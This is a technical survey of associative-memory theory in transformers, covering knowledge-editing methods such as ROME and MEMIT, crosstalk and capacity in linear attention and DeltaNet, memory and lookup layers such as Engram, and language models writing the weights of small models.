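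Edits sometimes fail to update facts that depend on the edited one. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also place his student years in Boston instead of Dublin. Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing methods succeeded on about 50% of such implications, compared with 90% of simple rewordings. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) also found that prominent methods often failed to update related facts consistently. Edits can cause unwanted changes to other facts too, which *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes to correlations between facts in the model's internal vectors. A geometric memory, which gives related items similar vectors, would produce such correlations.

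Adding "not" to an edit or a test question can leave an edited model's output almost unchanged. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found this with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and their negations. For ROME, this is partly because "not" comes after the subject, so the causal mask keeps it from affecting the key. Both sentences therefore retrieve the same edited value, and only later layers could process them differently.

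### Many edits in one model

The formula limits the disturbance from one edit but not the total from thousands. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits one after another and found that the model slowly lost other facts and abilities, then suddenly collapsed. With MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, the collapse began after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered the collapse did not cause one when the researchers made it first, so the damage had built up gradually. With ROME, by contrast, a single edit could disable the model.

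Part of the problem with ROME came from its original implementation. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) introduced a corrected version that preserved performance on other tasks through long sequences of edits, though each edit worked slightly less reliably. Large batches of edits remain difficult. In the MLP-swapping test by Garcia and colleagues, the weakest of the earlier editing methods scored about 30%.

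Better coverage of the keys can fix some of the other failures. Park and Jo found that edits to diffusion models worked for one-token answers but worked less well for longer ones, such as "Inter Miami". They had optimised the edit with both words hidden, but the model fills in one word before the other. Including these partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance.

Guo and colleagues averaged the key over many partly hidden versions of a statement. They also stored a separate key-value pair for the reverse direction, with the new answer as the key. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, while published editing methods for ordinary language models raised it by less than three percentage points. The edit stored each direction as its own association, so the model didn't infer the reverse fact from the forward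 one.

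## Architectures built on associative-memory theory

Another way to test the theory is to build a model from it. If the theory leads to a change that designers would otherwise have no reason to make, and the model improves, that is some evidence for the theory. The evidence is weaker when the change also has a simpler motive, or when the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### Layers designed from an energy function

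Ramsauer and colleagues released the first such designs, called Hopfield layers, in 2020. These layers apply the softmax retrieval step, once or repeatedly, to an input sequence, a trained list of patterns or a stored dataset. They did well on tasks such as classifying large sets of immune-receptor sequences. However, a Hopfield layer with one step and separate values is ordinary attention, so this success mainly shows that attention is useful outside language.

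In 2023 Benjamin Hoover and colleagues introduced the Energy Transformer, which replaces a stack of different blocks with one block applied repeatedly. Each pass lowers a single energy shared by all the tokens. They tested it on filling in hidden parts of images and on finding anomalies in graphs. Their work showed that gradient descent can train a transformer-like network with a true energy function. But a shared energy is incompatible with the causal mask of a language model.

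Masumura and Taki restored something that the match with attention leaves out. In the two-layer network of Krotov and Hopfield, the hidden neurons equal the current similarity scores only if they respond instantly. If they respond gradually, they retain a trace of earlier scores. Masumura and Taki therefore carried a running average of the scores from layer to layer:

$$h_n=\alpha\,h_{n-1}+(1-\alpha)\,s_n,$$

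where $s_n$ contains the scores that layer $n$ computes itself. The softmax then acts on $h_n$. With $\alpha=0.5$, a token whose running average was 4 still has a score of 2 if the next layer gives it 0.

This adds no parameters. On the WikiText-103 dataset, it lowered perplexity from 22.9 to 20.7 for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and from 20.9 to 19.6 for a 350-million-parameter version. In a Llama-style model, the gains on three datasets were only 0.2 to 0.4.

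Masumura and Taki attribute the gains to internal vectors that stay more distinct across positions. In the ordinary GPT-2, the cosine similarities between these vectors had a peak near 1, which the new layers removed. In image models without skip connections, where the vectors become alike fastest, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.6% with eight ordinary layers and 80.3% with eight new ones. With twelve layers, both fell to chance. A theorem in the paper gives weaker support, because it shows only that the new layers raise an upper bound on how different the vectors can remain.

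The theory deserves only part of the credit. Ruining He and colleagues had already passed attention scores between layers in their 2021 design, RealFormer, which didn't come from Hopfield networks. The derivation also means something different in a transformer, because a Hopfield network's hidden neurons accumulate scores against one fixed set of memories, while each transformer layer computes its scores with different keys. The experiment that varied the parts of the design separately can't explain the gains in language models, because it used a small image model in which the full design did slightly worse than ordinary attention.

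Xu and colleagues have a better claim that theory improved their architecture. Their theory specifies which matrices to tie so that each layer takes one gradient step on an energy, and it suggests that a second step within the layer should help. With two steps, tied attention did improve, and it could outperform a Llama baseline that had about twice as many attention parameters. Applying an ordinary layer twice brought little or no gain, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Sargolzaei found that repeating already trained attention to convergence did harm, but Xu and colleagues trained their models with the second step.

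Other ideas from the theory were less useful. Taking three or more steps brought no consistent gain, and rescaling each step with a learned matrix, as many optimisation methods do, barely helped. A model built entirely from two-step layers had perplexity comparable to Llama's, with half the attention parameters and two-thirds of the MLP parameters. A stricter test of the theory would compare its weight tying with arbitrary weight tying that saves as many parameters.

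### A memory written one token at a time

The theory has had more success with models that replace the KV cache with a memory of fixed size. Removing the softmax from attention leaves $o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(k_i\cdot q_t)\,v_i$. Since the query no longer sits inside an exponential, the model can add up the keys and values before the query arrives:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_tq_t.$$

In linear attention, the state $S_t$ is exactly Kohonen's outer-product memory, and each token adds one key-value pair to it. Unlike in softmax attention, the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

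The price is crosstalk, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) identifies as the central failure of this design. A simple case is a prompt that gives a locker code and later corrects it. Both codes have the same key, so the state returns the sum of their values. The delta rule, used in a design called DeltaNet, first looks up what the state already returns for the key and then stores only the difference:

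$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

Here $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the correction. With $\beta_t=1$ and a key $k_t$ of length 1, the new state returns exactly $v_t$ for that key, so $v_t$ replaces the old value. This update is ROME's rank-one edit without the adjustment for other keys.

Without that adjustment, the delta rule favours recent items, because a new write can damage older memories. In the earlier example, the keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ and the values are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. After the delta rule has written both pairs, the second key returns its value exactly, but the first returns $(0.6,0.64)$. The right answer's margin is then only 0.04, compared with 0.4 under plain addition.

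In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) observed this bias in one-layer models trained to copy random tokens. Models with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention copied the first 16 slightly better. Total recall was nearly the same, so the delta rule mostly changed which tokens the models recalled.

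### How much the state can hold

A state that must return every value exactly can store at most $d_k$ arbitrary key-value pairs, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys, because no more than $d_k$ keys can be linearly independent. In two dimensions, for example, a third key might equal $0.6k_1+0.8k_2$. Any matrix that returns $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the first two keys must then return $0.6v_1+0.8v_2$ for the third, whatever value the prompt paired with it. Neither longer value vectors nor the delta rule raises this limit.

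A language model usually needs only to pick the right token from a list, and then the dimension of the values, $d_v$, matters too. For a $d\times d$ matrix holding $n$ random pairs, the noise in each candidate's score is about $\sqrt n/d$. When keys and values have different dimensions, this becomes

$$\sqrt{n/S},$$

where $S$ is now the number of entries in the state, $d_kd_v$ for each head. The right answer scores about 1, give or take the same noise.

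Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Direct access attention*, provide data to test this formula. Their one-layer models received a list of word pairs and 64 distracting words, then had to output the partner of a word from the list, out of 512 possible answers. The linear-attention model had 22 heads with 12-dimensional keys and 32-dimensional values, for a total of 8,448 state entries. The calculated column below counts every token in the prompt as one random pair, because linear attention writes at every token.

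| Pairs in the list | Tokens in the prompt | Calculated accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 208 | 100% | 100% |
| 128 | 336 | 97% | 99% |
| 256 | 592 | 76% | 65% |
| 512 | 1,104 | 40% | 34% |

The calculation uses no fitted constants, although the measurements come from a single training run at each size. Softmax attention stayed at 100% throughout. Dennis and colleagues attribute the drop to the limit for exact recall, 12 pairs per head or 264 in all. The errors do begin at that limit, but it doesn't predict how quickly they grow.

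Lindqvist and Orvieto separated the two explanations by varying the shape of the state while keeping its number of entries fixed. They used a similar recall task with 4,096 possible answers. Recall changed little in most models when they made the keys up to four times longer or shorter than the values, or when they multiplied the parameter count. The number of pairs retrieved stayed near $S/32$. Capacity for this task therefore depends on the size of the whole state rather than the key dimension alone.

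The measured constant is also close to the theoretical one. In that experiment the models saw $S/16$ pairs, which makes the noise 0.25. At that noise level, random keys and values should score the right answer highest slightly over 60% of the time, and the models retrieved about half of the pairs. With a vocabulary four times larger, capacity fell from $S/32$ to $S/36$, a drop of 11%. The noise formula predicts a drop of about 14%, because more wrong candidates can score highest.

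Lindqvist and Orvieto used the smaller models to predict that one layer of the size used in their language models would retrieve roughly 3,600 pairs. They then trained layers of that size on prompts with 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

This is among the theory's clearest successes. The theory identifies the quantity that limits recall, gives roughly the right number, and explains why softmax attention doesn't have the same limit. As with parameter counts, a linear relationship alone would be weak evidence, but $S/32$ pairs with 4,096 possible answers carry only about 0.4 bits per state entry, far less than a floating-point number can hold. Crosstalk explains why recall fails so early and why accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing when the memory was full.

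A large enough state doesn't guarantee recall, though. Dennis and colleagues also trained a selective state-space model, a recurrent network similar to Mamba, with the same 8,448 state entries. It performed at chance from 64 pairs upwards, where linear attention still made no errors. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a less severe limitation for gated linear attention, which can also fade old content. It needed a larger state to reach 90% accuracy as the number of pairs grew, while softmax attention stayed above 99.9%.

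### Exact matches and direct addresses

Two recent designs avoid crosstalk by giving each key its own place in the memory. Dennis and colleagues convert each key into 12 signs, which select one of 4,096 cells per head. The model adds the key's value to that cell, and a query with the same signs reads it back. During training, a smooth version of this rule lets gradients move keys and queries towards matching signs. The trained model had perfect recall at every size from 8 to 512 pairs. With 512 pairs, its lookup took 1,694 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 2.1 million for softmax attention. But it needs a large table, most of which stays empty.

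*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) uses a dictionary that stores only the keys that occur. Keys and queries are again lists of signs, and each query retrieves the latest value stored under an identical key, or zero if there is none. Small models trained on 8 pairs recalled up to 4,096 almost perfectly. Softmax attention could also store large numbers of pairs after training on gradually longer lists. Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a gate that fades old content, failed once its fixed-size state held too many pairs.

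Brösamle compared the same designs on ordinary text by training language models with up to 834 million parameters and measuring how well they predicted the second word of a rare two-word phrase that had appeared earlier in the document. When the two occurrences were farthest apart, the earlier one lowered the exact-match model's loss by 2.1 nats and Gated DeltaNet's by only 0.7 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Softmax attention did better than both. Overall, the exact-match models performed only as well as softmax models with 55% to 57% as many parameters. Training seems to be part of the problem, because about 10% of the heads in the largest model never found a match.

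Exact matching also loses a defining feature of associative memory, the ability to retrieve an item from an approximate cue. A query that differs from a stored key in even one sign retrieves nothing. The model therefore has to learn projections that give related inputs identical codes, whereas softmax attention can use a near match.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found that capacity doesn't fully explain recall in language models either. They trained models with about 340 million parameters and tested how well each could reproduce a 4,096-token passage it had just read, given the correct preceding tokens at each step. DeltaNet predicted about half of the tokens correctly, hardly more than without reading the passage first. After further training on copying, the same architecture reached 99.8%, so its state had enough capacity, but the model hadn't learned to use it in ordinary training.

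This is probably because such recall is rarely needed. Only 1.7% of the tokens in the sample completed a rare two-word phrase that had already appeared in the context. Repeating some sentences in the training text and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context closed the gap to a normally trained softmax model on distant repeated phrases, but made general language modelling slightly worse. The models' recall was well below the limit set by crosstalk theory.

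### Lookup tables for trained knowledge

Other designs apply the key-value idea to memory stored in a model's weights. An MLP layer compares its input with every key, so enlarging the layer increases the computation per token. A memory layer has far more entries but reads only the few with the highest scores.

Finding those few would normally take as many comparisons as there are entries. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) avoids this by building each key from two halves, so 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves give 1,048,576 full keys. The layer splits the query in two and compares each part with its own list, which takes 2,048 comparisons of half-length vectors. It then keeps the best $k$ halves from each list, adds their scores in every combination, and selects the $k$ highest sums. These are the exact top $k$, because any full key with a lower-ranked half scores below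 at least $k$ others. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three MLP layers with memory layers that shared one table. The table had about a million entries in most of their comparisons and 64 million in the largest. For a base model of 373 million parameters, with nearly equal computation per token, the results on two tests of factual knowledge were:

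| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.37 billion | 17.7 | 2.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.83 billion | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| Improved memory layers | 1.43 billion | 28.1 | 5.8 |

The comparison with the ordinary transformer shows that extra parameters can store more facts even when each token uses very few of those parameters. The comparison with the mixture of experts is more relevant to the theory, because that model scored lower despite having more parameters. Its lower score may be partly an artifact of the experiment, since Berges and colleagues chose experts by one rule in training and another in testing.

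*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University that uses an even simpler lookup. Engram converts the last two and the last three tokens into table addresses with eight fixed hash functions each, so a token reads 16 rows at each of the two layers that have a table. A gate then compares the retrieved content with the residual stream and weakens that content if it doesn't fit the context. Only the gate depends on similarity, so the lookup itself is closer to ordinary memory than to associative memory. The misspelled name in Hopfield's example would lead to unrelated rows.

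The main test compared two models that each had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion of them per token. One was a mixture of experts, and the other had fewer experts and a 5.7-billion-parameter table.

| Test | Mixture of experts | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about less popular subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
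| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Finding several items in a long prompt | 84.2 | 97.0 |

(For the last test, both models had extra training on long texts.)

The small gains on plain factual questions fit the finding that knowledge capacity depends on the total number of parameters, which was the same in both models. To explain the larger gains elsewhere, Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary model uses its early layers to recognize that a phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one person. A table supplies this directly and leaves those layers free for other work. In support, they found that the internal vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model.

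A table can't replace the rest of the network. In smaller models, performance was best when the table got 20% to 25% of the parameters that a given token leaves unused, and it fell when the table got much more. Berges and colleagues likewise found that replacing more than about three MLP layers reduced performance, so MLP layers evidently do more than look things up.

### Weights written by hand

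The most literal use of the theory requires no training. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three language models to write the weights of a much smaller model. The language models received ten example questions from ARC, a set of four-option school science questions. When free to choose the design, all three wrote plain sentences and compiled each one into a row of a sparse table.

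In the first model by Claude Opus 5.5, the table had 4,288 rows, each marking about seven of 3,368 concepts. If $k_i$ is row $i$, $q$ marks the concepts in the question and $o_c$ marks those that option $c$ adds, the main part of the score is

$$s_c=\max_i\,(k_i\cdot q)(k_i\cdot o_c).$$

The same row serves as both key and value, as in an autoassociative memory. The question and the right option together act as an incomplete copy of that row. When the question was which adaptation helps a bird fly, the option "hollow bones" scored 70 with the row "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". The other options scored 13 to 22 with their best rows.

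This model answered 50.8% of 3,530 test questions correctly, and a version refined over five generations reached 54.4%. When Claude Opus 5.5 had to write its facts into a two-layer transformer, accuracy was 36.1%. Crosstalk is a plausible cause of the lower accuracy. The written transformers scored 8 points lower than a plain keyword search over the same sentences, while the first tables scored nearly 4 points higher than one. On a related task, one writer measured the loss directly and found that packing about 2,800 answer words into 58 dimensions lowered the score from 0.37 to about 0.25.

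Separate rows also make edits local. Deleting one sentence from Claude's tables changed about one answer in the whole test. The same deletion changed about five answers in one written transformer and about 1,350 in another. The second transformer drew all its word vectors from one random sequence, so the deletion shifted them.

The writers' choice of a table is weaker evidence, because keyword search is a well-known method for these questions and they may have copied it. When Ok and Lee forbade fact rows, Claude Opus 5.5 instead built an outer-product-style memory of superposed random vectors. That memory needed more than 100 times as many nonzero values and scored 45.6%.

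A working design proves that its mechanism can produce the answers, but a trained transformer may reach the same answers differently. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small pretrained model fine-tuned on ARC questions, scored 82.1%. Ok and Lee's tables give each fact its own row, whereas the bit counts show that trained transformers must store facts in shared parameters.
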